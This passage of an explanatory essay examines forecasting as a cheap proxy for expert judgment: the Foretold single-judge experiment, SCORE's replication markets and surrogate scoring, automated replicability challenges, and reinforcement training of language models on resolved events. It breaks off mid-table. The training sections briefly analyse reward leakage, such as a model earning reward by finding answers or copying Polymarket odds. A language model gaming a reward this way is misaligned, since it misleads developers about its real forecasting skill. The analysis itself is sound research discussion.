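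That makes Van Nostrand's priors a weak benchmark. Suppose a forecaster gives the right answer a probability of 0.0625, which scores −4. Averaging this with an uninformed 0.5 raises the probability to 0.28 and the score to −1.8, without adding any information about the question. This closes more than half of the gap between −4 and −0.5. The organisers suspected that most of the forecasters' contribution may have come from adding uncertainty. A fairer test would compare the forecasters with the priors widened by a fixed formula.

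Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. Besides the added uncertainty, the organisers suggest two reasons for this: the first forecaster on most questions happened to be one of the best, and later forecasters stuck too closely to the average shown on screen. The success of plain averaging is less surprising. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, a much larger study, 208 academic experts predicted the effects of 15 treatments in an experiment, and their average forecast was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual ones.

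The comparison with the crowdworkers is also weaker than it looks. The organisers added this group after the main experiment had finished. The crowdworkers spent less effort and didn't know that Van Nostrand would be the judge, so they had less chance of working out how she thinks. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two groups also overlapped for most of the experiment. The overlap may matter least, because both groups found the same claims hard, which widens the intervals without favouring either group. The network-adjacent forecasters also scored better on every claim. Their lead was probably real, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it came from skill, effort or familiarity with the judge.

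The result may also not be typical. The organisers had earlier run two smaller experiments, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, in which the combined forecasts predicted the evaluations poorly.

### Was it worth the cost?

To measure the benefit, the organisers treated the mean of Van Nostrand's final distribution as the truth. They then calculated how much the forecasters had improved on her prior, as a share of her own improvement. They estimated the cost from a survey of how the participants valued their time. The forecasts cost about 120 per cent as much as Van Nostrand's research, and the ratio of benefit to cost was about 72 or 73 per cent. Multiplying the two figures implies that the forecasters supplied roughly 87 per cent as much information as she did.

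For these ten claims, asking Van Nostrand directly would have taken less effort and been more informative, even without counting the time the organisers spent running the project. They present the result as an "existence proof" that forecasters can do this kind of work, and didn't design the experiment to show that forecasting saves effort. Forecasters can work on many claims at once, so a ratio below 1 may still be acceptable when the judge has no time left. The ratio should also improve with fewer forecasters, if the first two really account for most of the benefit.

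A commenter on *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* doubted that this achieves much. The organisers estimated that forecasters spent an average of 30 minutes on each claim, not much less than the judge's 45. If the forecasters are capable researchers, the method may just replace one researcher with several. One of the organisers replied that being able to hand over the work is useful in itself, and that some forecasters had little experience.

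The costs matter less if the judge is much more expensive than the forecasters. But the organisers worried that outsiders may be worst at predicting the answers to the questions that are worth a great expert's time. They imagine a venture capitalist who asks a crowd to predict which start-ups she will fund. The crowd always says "no investment" and is right 99 times out of 100, but the one exception would have earned more than everything else in her portfolio. A random check of 5 per cent of the start-ups would have only a one in twenty chance of including it.

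### Predicting the judge or finding the truth

Before Van Nostrand began her research, the organisers gave her a summary of the forecasters' comments. It included their sources and arguments but left out their probabilities and overall opinions. She saw everything else only after reaching her conclusions, and didn't change any of them.

The filtering prevented her from copying the forecasts, but it didn't make her research independent. If a forecaster finds a striking source, it can shift both his forecast and her verdict, making them agree more closely than if she had started from scratch. The effect could be large, since she thought the comments saved her up to an hour on some questions. The organisers propose repeating the experiment on questions with known answers while hiding the comments from the judge.

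In a working system where the judge mainly checks calibration, as *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* suggests, she may as well begin with the forecasters' comments. But reading them contaminates the result of an experiment on whether forecasters can predict independent research.

The forecasters may also have agreed with Van Nostrand because they shared her mistakes. Another reader suggested that people from the same intellectual circles might be biased against the same conventional wisdom. A shared bias would raise the forecasters' scores without making their answers about British law or French wages more accurate. The crowdworkers probably had less in common with her, so their scores would not benefit in this way.

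A more basic objection, also from the comments on Part 1, is that an employer could instead hire ten people to research ten questions each and pay them according to how good the work seems. She could then reward someone for showing that she is wrong. By contrast, a forecaster who thinks the judge is biased earns most by predicting the biased answer. He also gains nothing from private information that the judge won't discover in her own research.

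The organisers replied that scores are easier to compare and combine than reports, and that forecasters can learn from seeing the group's current estimate. They also suggested asking forecasters for two numbers, one for what the judge will conclude and one for what they believe themselves. A forecaster who predicts the judge well but disagrees with her may know something she doesn't or may just be stubborn, so his disagreement is a reason for her to look again rather than proof that she was wrong.

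Van Nostrand's conclusions were only partly hindsight verdicts, because the industrial revolution was long over and the only thing that changed between her first and last estimates was how much she had read. The forecasters could look up much of the same evidence, but someone forecasting the verdict on a flood plan can't, because that verdict depends on winters that haven't happened yet.

### Later trials

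In *Predicting the Value of Small Altruistic Projects* (2020), published a year after the Foretold results, the forecaster Nuño Sempere describes an experiment on choosing between charitable projects. He asked people to predict how many upvotes each project would receive. They could tell more popular projects from less popular ones to some extent, but were generally too optimistic. Sempere chose upvotes partly because they are simple to forecast, and he initially thought they would track a project's impact fairly well. But readers can upvote a project without investigating it, so an upvote is closer to an immediate rating than to Van Nostrand's six hours of research.

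*Forecasting Social Science*, by DellaVigna and Vivalt, analyses 53,298 forecasts of research findings from a public platform. The forecasts covered 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast still predicted the actual effects quite well. This is much stronger evidence than ten claims from one book. However, the forecasters were predicting what an experiment would find, not how a particular person would weigh conflicting evidence.

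### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

Before the Foretold experiment, researchers at Oxford and the research organisation Ought had tried to train algorithms to predict careful judgments. The documentation for their code, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, gives the example of a blog headline, "San Juan city council votes unanimously to impeach Trump-hating mayor." Most people can guess at once whether this is true, but would need to research it to be sure. Quick guesses take little time and partly indicate what the same people would conclude later. A developer might therefore collect many quick guesses and only a few slow judgments, then train an algorithm on both.

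Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tested this with more than 800 people and about 25,000 judgments. In one task, people estimated the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, for example that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They answered within 15 seconds, could revise their answer over the next 60, and then had another 180 to settle on a slow judgment. In the other task, they assessed statements by American politicians and journalists. They could search the web, and the three periods lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

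The algorithms had to predict the slow judgments. In some tests, Evans and colleagues removed most of the slow judgments from the training data to imitate a shortage of careful answers. The table shows the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the one the person gave. The regression, one of the two methods that worked best, uses other people's answers to the same question, but not the question's wording or who is answering.

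| Method of prediction | Error on quantities | Error on political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Regression, with all slow judgments in the training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Regression, with slow judgments for 10% of cases | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| Regression, with slow judgments for 3% of cases | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Predict people's average answer, knowing whether the claim is true | 0.111 | 0.112 |

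With only 3 per cent of the slow judgments, the regression kept about 60 per cent of its advantage over always answering 50 per cent on the quantities, and about 70 per cent on the political statements. This suggests that quick guesses can replace many slow judgments, though the full advantage on the political statements was small, at only 0.014.

The experiment also shows how far a forecast of people's judgments can differ from a forecast of the truth. Evans and colleagues tested a forecast that everyone would give the correct answer with complete confidence. Its errors were 0.216 and 0.242, much larger than those from always predicting 50 per cent, because people were often unsure or mistaken.

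Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the slow judgments differed less from the quick ones than they had hoped, and that they had fewer than 2,500 questions for each task. They also couldn't reliably tell differences between people from noise, so the algorithms learned little about how any one person thinks. Foretold's forecasters, by contrast, could read Van Nostrand's earlier reviews. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* now lists the app that collected the data as discontinued.

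The regression can't forecast the answer to a question that nobody has answered yet. A language model that understands the question could, and Evans and colleagues thought that one able to predict the truth would improve the results. Language models have become far more capable since 2018. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, includes a system with a Brier score of 0.108 on questions about events, against a median of 0.111 for people with outstanding forecasting records. However, the events had already happened, and the system's developers acknowledge that some answers may have leaked into its search results. Predicting what Van Nostrand would conclude also requires modelling how she weighs evidence. But if a language model could do this even moderately well, the cost would be much lower, because the 120 per cent in the Foretold experiment was almost entirely for people's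 time.

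## Forecasting which published findings will hold up

The Foretold experiment covered ten claims from one book. In 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a programme that collected forecasts on thousands of published claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Forecasters predicted whether each claim would replicate, meaning that researchers who tested it on new data would get a similar result. Replications are slow and expensive, so everyone involved knew that most of the forecasts would never be checked against one.

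SCORE suits this kind of forecasting because its verdict, whether a replication finds a statistically significant effect in the original direction, is more objective than a human judgment of consequences. The success rate still depends heavily on the standard, and ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent when Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, applied 13 standards to SCORE's replications. But when analysts gave their own opinion on whether a finding had replicated, they almost always went by statistical significance (the correlation was 0.98). Forecasting the replication's result was therefore nearly the same as forecasting the analysts' verdict, which would not be true of forecasting a flood plan's results and people's verdict on it.

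Even a replication result is only a proxy for the truth. If the original study and the replication use the same faulty measure, both can produce the same effect and lead to a wrong conclusion about what it means.

### From 3,900 papers to 37 checked forecasts

The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that works on the reliability of research, coordinated the sampling and the replications. According to its *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the team sampled claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. Two independent groups of people then forecast whether 3,000 of those claims would hold up.

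| Stage | Papers | Share of the 3,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled, with at least one claim extracted | 3,900 | 100% |
| Forecast by both human teams | 3,000 | 77% |
| Eligible for replication | 1,500 | 38% |
| Replication started | 198 | 5.1% |
| Replication completed | 164 | 4.2% |
| Used to check the human forecasts | 37 | 0.9% |

Some papers contributed several claims, so the 164 completed papers cover 274 claims. The original result replicated for 49.3 per cent of papers and 55.1 per cent of claims.

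Random sampling narrowed the pool to 1,500 eligible papers and kept the mix of disciplines almost unchanged. After that, a paper was replicated only if a willing team had the money, time and expertise. Replicators completed work on 16 per cent of the eligible psychology papers, but only 7 or 8 per cent of those in political science and education. The results are therefore a less reliable guide to claims that were hard to test.

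The verdicts also came late. One of the two teams finished collecting forecasts in September 2020, but the pandemic delayed the replications. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021), a doctoral thesis by a member of that team, therefore presented the plan for analysing the forecasts before their outcomes were known. The main results appeared in April 2026.

### Trading on claims that nobody may test

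That team, Replication Markets, ran monthly rounds of about 300 claims. Each round had a week of surveys followed by two weeks of trading. A "Yes" share was worth one point if replicators tested the claim and succeeded, and a "No" share was worth one point if they tested it and failed. If nobody tested the claim, both were worthless.

*You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) invited forecasters to a project in which an independent team would randomly choose about 200 claims for testing. The organisers planned prizes of about $900 for each claim they expected replicators to test, or $9,000 a round, and shared the money in proportion to the points each trader earned. This is the remedy for random audits described earlier, in which checked items pay more to make up for the unchecked ones. In *Replication Markets*, Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) state the general rule that if replicators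 test claim *i* with probability pᵢ, the market should multiply the payoffs on that claim by 1/pᵢ.

The rule works only if the organisers know each pᵢ. A flat rate per tested claim assumes that all claims are equally likely to be tested, and they weren't. Suppose a psychology claim and a political science claim are both priced at 0.5, and a trader thinks the first has a 0.5 chance of replicating and the second a 0.8 chance. If replicators test both, each point she spends on "Yes" shares returns an average of 1 point for the psychology claim and 1.6 for the political science claim. But if she guesses that replicators are twice as likely to test the psychology claim, the ratio of expected returns becomes 1 to 0.8. She then does better by buying shares in the psychology claim, whose price she thinks is already right, than in the political science claim, which she thinks is underpriced. Keeping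 her points wouldn't help, because traders lost any points they hadn't invested when the market closed.

Traders dealt with an automated market maker based on the logarithmic scoring rule. Someone who moves the price of "Yes" from p to q, and whose claim replicators then test, gains

100 × log₂(q/p)

points if the replication succeeds, and 100 × log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − p)], which is a loss when q is higher than p, if it fails. In other words, she earns the amount by which she improved the market's logarithmic score. Moving a price from 0.4 to 0.6 costs about 58 points. A trader received 300 points per round, plus a bonus of up to 30 per cent for taking part regularly, so she could make only five or six corrections of that size among 300 claims.

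Liu and colleagues report 1,729 trades by 218 active traders in the first round, an average of about six per claim. Earlier replication markets had averaged 76, and Gordon found that it took 69 trades to achieve 90 per cent of those markets' total reduction in error. Many of SCORE's prices can't have moved far from their starting values. The organisers had based these on the original study's p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. A claim started at 0.8 if its p-value was 0.001 or less, at 0.4 if between 0.001 and 0.01, and at 0.3 if higher.

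### Paying for surveys before any result exists

The surveys had a different payment scheme because the organisers wanted to award prizes every month and thought a long wait would put people off. The scheme used surrogate scoring, which compares each forecast with an imperfect stand-in for the outcome and then corrects for the stand-in's errors.

Let s be the stand-in, with 1 for "replicates" and 0 for "doesn't replicate". Let e₀ be the probability that s is 1 when the claim would really fail, and e₁ the probability that s is 0 when it would really succeed. If S(q, s) is the Brier penalty for a forecast q, the surrogate penalty is

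[(1 − e₁₋ₛ) × S(q, s) − eₛ × S(q, 1 − s)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

Suppose both error rates are 0.2 and a forecaster reports 0.7. Her penalty is −0.043 if the stand-in is 1 and 0.623 if it is 0. For a claim that would replicate, the stand-in is 1 four times out of five, so her expected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, the same as her Brier penalty under the real outcome. For a claim that would fail, the expected penalty is 0.49, which also matches the Brier penalty. An honest forecast therefore does best on average, even though nobody knows the outcome.

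A stand-in with known error rates is hard to find. Replication Markets created one from the forecasts. For each claim, it randomly drew "replicates" or "does not replicate", with the probability of "replicates" equal to the crowd's average forecast. It then estimated the error rates from everyone's answers across many claims. For the prizes, it applied the method to a rank-based score instead of the Brier score. The method can correct for random errors but not for a mistake that nearly everyone makes. If most forecasters trust a famous effect that is spurious, the stand-in will usually be "replicates", and the few who doubt the effect will score badly.

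Liu and colleagues acknowledge that without real outcomes they couldn't claim with much confidence to have found the best forecasters. The survey forecasts correlated strongly with the market prices, but shared mistakes would also produce that correlation. The prizes may also have encouraged exaggerated forecasts. For each batch of ten claims, only the top four participants won money ($80, $40, $20 and $20), so they gained nothing by playing safe and finishing in the middle.

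### Group discussion

The second team, repliCATS, was based at the University of Melbourne and relied on structured discussion. Its method, the IDEA protocol, is named for its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Participants judged each claim in two rounds, with a chance to discuss it and revise their views, and the team then combined their answers mathematically. *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the resulting dataset, reports 38 ways of combining the answers. The dataset also includes the participants' written reasons, which a market price doesn't provide.

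Discussion can help when one member notices a flaw in the study that the others missed. It can also make people's errors more alike, which makes averaging their answers less useful. SCORE compared two complete systems with different participants, so its results can't separate the effect of discussion from that of payment or recruitment.

### How much skill the human forecasts show

Mody and 33 co-authors report the results of both methods in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*. They checked the forecasts against 37 high-powered replications. Each team had several sets of scores, depending on how it combined its participants' answers. The median set from Replication Markets classified 73 per cent of the claims correctly, and the best 76 per cent. For repliCATS the median was 68 per cent and the best was 78. (The Center for Open Science's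 press release gives the two best figures in the opposite order.)

These figures are hard to interpret without a base rate. If the 37 claims resemble SCORE's replications as a whole, about half replicated, and a forecaster who gave the same answer for every claim would be right 50 to 55 per cent of the time. The table also includes the results of four earlier replication projects, which Gordon pooled.

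| Forecasts | Claims checked | Correct | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier projects, prediction markets | 103 | 73% | 51% |
| Earlier projects, surveys | 103 | 66% | 51% |
| Replication Markets, median and best | 37 | 73% and 76% | roughly 50–55% |
| repliCATS, median and best | 37 | 68% and 78% | roughly 50–55% |

People seem to know something about which findings will hold up, but 37 claims is a small sample. The two teams' best results, 76 and 78 per cent, represent 28 and 29 correct answers, a difference of one claim. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 28 out of 37 runs from about 60 to 87 per cent. Both best results also probably overstate accuracy, because someone picked them out after seeing the outcomes. The interval for the median repliCATS result, 25 out of 37, starts at 51 per cent, which barely rules out guessing.

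Accuracy also doesn't reflect how confident the forecasts were. Mody and co-authors therefore report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen claim that replicated received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that failed. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The median was 0.76 for both teams.

A simple rule based on p-values is a tougher comparison than the base rate. Gordon found that in the earlier projects, about 74 per cent of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, against 28 per cent of the rest. Since 50 of the 103 findings replicated, these percentages imply that 46 were in the first group and 57 in the second. Someone who predicted that only the first group would replicate would have been right about 34 successes and 41 failures, or 75 findings in all, the same number as the prediction markets.

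The traders' prices still carried finer information than a yes-or-no count can show. They had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, against 0.46 for the two p-value groups. But 73 per cent accuracy doesn't prove expert insight. In SCORE, where the starting prices came from p-values and trading was thin, the best test of what the traders added is whether the final prices were more accurate than the starting prices. Gordon's plan, written before the data came in, included this comparison.

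Most of the earlier markets' errors were predictions that a finding would replicate when it did not. *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) reports that the markets were right in 28 of the 31 cases where they predicted failure, but in only 47 of the 72 where they predicted success. On average, the forecasts were about ten percentage points too high. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in forecasts about classic psychology experiments. The markets predicted that 70 per cent would replicate and the survey predicted 65 per cent, but only 57 per cent did. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for the survey, whose confidence interval included zero. The researchers concluded that people learn much more from running a replication than from forecasting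 it.

Forecasts with these weaknesses may still be good enough for choosing which studies to examine more closely. In the Center for Open Science's *Decision markets predict replicability of online experiments*, 162 social scientists traded on whether findings from a leading journal would replicate. The organisers then replicated the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. The original result held up for 83 per cent of the highest-priced studies and 33 per cent of the lowest-priced. This is a much easier test than SCORE's, since it leaves out nearly all the studies the traders were unsure about.

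### Machines that learned from the human forecasts

If a program could do as well as these groups, it could assess every new paper at little cost. SCORE funded three attempts: Synthetic Markets, a market in which software agents traded; MACROSCORE; and A+, which analysed the structure of a paper's arguments. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found that none of the three could separate findings that replicated from those that didn't.

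Part of the reason may be that the developers had thousands of human forecasts but few replication outcomes, so they designed the systems to predict what human experts would say. The systems matched the overall spread of human judgments modestly well, but information is lost when people forecast an outcome and again when a program imitates their forecast. Suppose people are right about 75 per cent of claims and a program agrees with them on 60 per cent, regardless of whether they are right. The program will be right on 55 per cent (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25), which would be hard to distinguish from guessing in a test of a few dozen claims.

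A later project mixed the two approaches. In its artificial markets, developers train software agents on hundreds of past replications. Profitable agents stay in the market and produce slightly altered copies of themselves, while those that lose money drop out. The final price of a "will replicate" share is the forecast. In the hybrid markets, people trade alongside the agents and bring knowledge that the agents can't extract from a paper. In live experiments with participants from several disciplines, the hybrid markets matched or outperformed the artificial ones in all but a few cases.

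The artificial markets didn't set a high standard, however. According to a reader's review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, their final prices all lay between about 0.62 and 0.76, so they predicted success for all 30 test claims. Anyone who pushed the price of a dubious claim below 0.5 would have improved the forecasts. An improvement over these markets supports adding people to a weak program, but it doesn't show that a group of people would forecast better with the program than without it.

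### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In 2025 the Center for Open Science invited outside teams to predict whether published claims would replicate, using language models or any other automated method. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes the first of three rounds. Each team received hundreds of outcomes from earlier replication projects for training. For each new claim, teams received its text, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. Teams could submit up to three sets of probabilities, and the organisers compared them by their best set. A team that answered 0.5 to everything would have a Brier score of 0.25, and one that chose its probabilities at random would expect about 0.33.

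| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Replication rate of each team's top-rated fifth minus that of its bottom-rated fifth | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The failure of all ten teams in round one is surprising given what Gordon found about p-values. If someone had given each of the 103 earlier findings a probability of 0.74 or 0.28, depending on its p-value, the Brier score would have been about 0.20. That slightly overstates the rule's accuracy, because the two probabilities were calculated from the same findings. But the teams had p-values for many claims, along with much other information, and none scored as low as 0.25. Either they used the information badly or the patterns in the older replications, most of them in psychology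 and economics, didn't hold for SCORE's wider range of papers.

The second explanation fits what happened next. Before round two, the organisers released the outcomes from round one, so the teams could train on claims from the same programme. All 15 teams then beat 0.25. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that median AUC rose from 0.53 in round one to 0.66 in round two, and median accuracy from 51 to 63 per cent. The best models matched or beat earlier efforts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison. But seven of the 15 teams were new, so some of the improvement may have come from better entrants rather than better training data. The Center for Open Science would consider automated prediction workable once scores were consistently below 0.20.

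In round three, only eight of the 15 teams scored below 0.25, and several scored quite high. The claims in this round came from a different project, on health behaviour. The models still told stronger claims from weaker ones to a considerable extent. Claims in the top-rated fifth replicated 61 per cent of the time, and those in the bottom fifth 29 per cent. Calibration seems to have suffered more. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had anchored their predictions to the replication rate in the earlier rounds. It describes that rate as about ten percentage points higher than in round three, though its published figures put the gap at six points for round one and nine for round two.

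We can calculate how much such an anchor worsens a score with the earlier formula for the expected Brier penalty, p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is now the share of claims that replicate. A team that knew nothing about the individual claims and answered 0.55 throughout would have scored about 0.248 in round two. In round three the same answer would have scored 0.46 × 0.54 + 0.09² = 0.257. The change in the base rate was therefore enough to move a weak model from just below 0.25 to just above it, but not enough to produce a very bad score. The Center for Open Science also found that the claims most confidently predicted to replicate did so much less often than predicted, which suggests that some models were overconfident as well as anchored too high.

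The teams could hardly have known that the rate would be lower. Even if 55 per cent of health behaviour findings would replicate, about one in six samples of 41 would show a rate of 46 per cent or less. So the lower rate may reflect a real difference between the fields or just chance. The Center for Open Science has promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's automated predictions.

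A team that moves to a new field can correct its forecasts for a different base rate only if someone has measured that rate. If the true rate is near 50 per cent, estimating it to within ten points takes about 100 replications, more than twice as many as round three had.

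## Training language models to forecast events that later resolve

Elections, court rulings and the weather produce outcomes without anyone having to run a replication. Developers can ask a language model how likely an event is, wait until it resolves, and use the forecast's score as the reward. The training signal is therefore a delayed label.

Training language models to forecast events extends reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers to math or coding problems and training makes successful answers more likely. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses events that have already resolved, so it doesn't have to wait for outcomes, and removes everything published after the forecast date from the model's input. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses events that haven't happened yet, stores the model's work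 and adds the reward once the outcome is known.

### One question in both systems

One of FutureWorld's sample questions is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 will be 84–85°F. The model receives the question at 20:00 the day before, without any background, and must search the web at least once before giving a probability. It makes four separate attempts, and the system stores the searches, reasoning and forecast from each.

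At 20:30 the next day, a program looks up the outcome and gives each attempt a score of −(q − Y)², the negative of the Brier penalty. A forecast of 0.6 scores −0.16 if the temperature was in the range and −0.36 if it wasn't. An attempt that doesn't end in a valid probability scores −1, the same as a forecast of 0 or 1 that turns out to be wrong.

Future-as-Label could use a question like this months later. The model would receive the question and a selection of news published by April 17, and would be unable to search for more. It would make four forecasts, each a probability q that the event happens. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, would read later news and decide whether the event happened, without seeing the forecasts. Each forecast would earn a logarithmic score of ln q if the event happened and ln(1 − q) if it did not. Turtel and colleagues keep q between 0.001 and 0.999,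 so the lowest possible reward is about −6.9.

Both systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares attempts at the same question. In Future-as-Label, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the four attempts at that question. The table shows the advantages for four invented forecasts of the Dallas temperature.

| Forecast | Reward if yes | Advantage if yes | Reward if no | Advantage if no |
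|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.90 | −0.11 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.20 | −0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.20 | −0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.90 | −0.92 | −0.52 |

Training makes all the text of an attempt, including the reasoning before the numerical forecast, more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Because all four attempts are scored against the same outcome, an unusually hard question doesn't count against all of them.

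### What the training achieved

Turtel and colleagues generated 5,620 yes-or-no questions from news reports, on subjects such as politics, economics and corporate decisions. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 of them and kept 500 for testing. They also tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. The events resolved within days or weeks of the forecast.

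The baselines were the untrained model, the median of seven of its forecasts, and an untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across ten bands of forecasts.

| | Metaculus: Brier | Metaculus: calibration error | Generated questions: Brier | Generated questions: calibration error |
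|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The trained model did better than the much larger one on every measure. But the untrained model was a weak starting point, since it scored barely better than answering 0.5 to every question would. Much of the problem was overconfidence or some other systematic distortion. The square of the calibration error is a rough lower limit on how much perfect recalibration would reduce a Brier score. For the untrained model on Metaculus questions, that limit is 0.218², or about 0.047, which is more than two-thirds of the 0.068 improvement from training.

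A developer can correct such distortions with a simple formula fitted to past forecasts, without retraining the model. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this improved the Brier scores of Metaculus's forecasting bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Turtel and colleagues don't include a recalibrated baseline, so it is hard to tell how much their model learned about the world rather than about its own confidence. They work for Lightning Rod Labs, which makes the tool that generated the questions, but they have published the model and data for others to check.

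Han and colleagues trained three smaller models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on live questions for eight days. Their system collected about 2,000 candidate questions a day from 72 websites and kept 500, chosen to cover a range of subjects. On average, 36 per cent of the answers were still missing after a day, so the system dropped those questions, leaving roughly 320 a day for training.

The researchers saved a copy of each model every day, then tested all the copies on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved with more days of training, though the paper shows the gains mostly as curves and gives few numbers. The trained models also improved on questions with several options or a numerical answer, and sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

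However, the models could look up betting odds. A model that learns to find and repeat the price on Polymarket, a prediction market, will score higher without getting better at forecasting events that nobody is betting on. Han and colleagues leave open how much this contributed.

### Keeping the future out of the input

A model that trains on old events can earn high rewards by finding the answer instead of forecasting it. To guard against this, Turtel and colleagues generate questions only from news published before the forecast date, use publishers' timestamps to filter the model's input, and exclude articles whose date is missing or unclear. All the training events resolve after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its original training text ends. The test forecasts are dated later than all the training forecasts.

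The first training forecasts are dated July 1, just after the June 2024 training cutoff that Lu (2025) lists for Qwen3-32B in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*. If some later text got into the original training data, it might contain a few of the answers. Telling the model to ignore them would not help much. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which models told to treat an outcome as unknown still had Brier scores 52 per cent apart from those of models that had not been trained on it.

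Publishers can also revise an article without changing its date. For 334 questions, Lu collected the news afterwards and filtered it by date; for another 130, she collected it on the day each question opened. The models didn't do significantly better on the first set, which is somewhat reassuring, but they read short summaries that may have left out details that revealed the outcome.

Timestamps cannot prevent bias in the choice of questions. Turtel and colleagues discard questions that the second model can't resolve with high confidence. If a merger goes ahead, newspapers report it, but if nothing happens, there may be no article to settle the question. Discarding unresolved questions could then leave too many questions about events that happened, and the model being trained would learn a base rate that is too high.

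The second model also makes mistakes. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an expert check 100 answers from a similar automatic system. Two were the opposite of what happened, and two more belonged to questions the system should have thrown out. Training on mistakes like these makes a model slightly too cautious. If 2 per cent of outcomes are reversed at random, a model that correctly estimates an event's chance at 0.99 earns the best average reward by reporting 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02, or about 0.97.

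FutureWorld avoids most of these problems because the answers don't exist yet when the model makes its forecasts. But its developers have to wait for every reward, and they chose questions that resolve within a day.

### Why one outcome is a noisy grade

Suppose the true chance that the Dallas temperature falls in the range is 0.2. Over many such days, the attempt that forecasts 0.2 has the highest average advantage, about 0.10, and the attempt that forecasts 0.6 has the lowest, about −0.23. But on the one day in five when the temperature falls in the range, training reinforces the reasoning behind 0.6 more than any other.

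Bosse and colleagues describe each outcome as a single draw from a probability distribution, so telling good forecasters from bad ones takes many questions. If an event has a 0.7 chance, a forecaster who says 0.7 will have a Brier penalty 0.01 lower on average than one who says 0.6, but the worse forecaster will still score better on 30 per cent of such questions. The expected difference would reach twice its standard error after about 340 independent questions.

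Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, argue that outcomes are too slow and noisy to train on. They examined 150 attempts by advanced AI systems at 30 Polymarket questions and looked for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. Attempts with these errors predicted the outcome correctly about as often as attempts without them.

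They conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But the same result could mean that these errors do little harm to forecasts. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because it uses only 30 outcomes, each shared by several attempts. It also counts only whether the forecast was on the right side of 0.5, so it would miss an error that turned a reasonable forecast of 0.6 into an overconfident 0.95.

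### Rewarding the reasoning instead

Chai and colleagues replace the outcome with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to mark another model's reasoning before the event resolves. The rubric covers search, evidence, inference, probability and the record the model keeps of its work. Each of these five areas has three criteria worth up to two points each, and the reward is the share of points earned. A model that scores 5, 4, 6, 3 and 6 in the five areas earns 24 of 30 points, for a reward of 0.8. If it invents a fact or commits another serious violation, its reward is −1 regardless of its other marks.

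The model also has a tool for summarising its findings and clearing everything else from its context. The summary records its current probabilities, the evidence, past searches and what to look into next. Each stretch of work between summaries gets its own score, so a careless search near the start needn't reduce the reward for careful reasoning at the end.

The table shows Brier scores for a 35-billion-parameter model at each stage of development. ForecastBench is a regular test that includes questions from prediction markets and statistical series. The second set is 126 Polymarket questions from late August and early September 2026.

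| | ForecastBench | Polymarket questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| With the summarising tool | not submitted | 0.193 |
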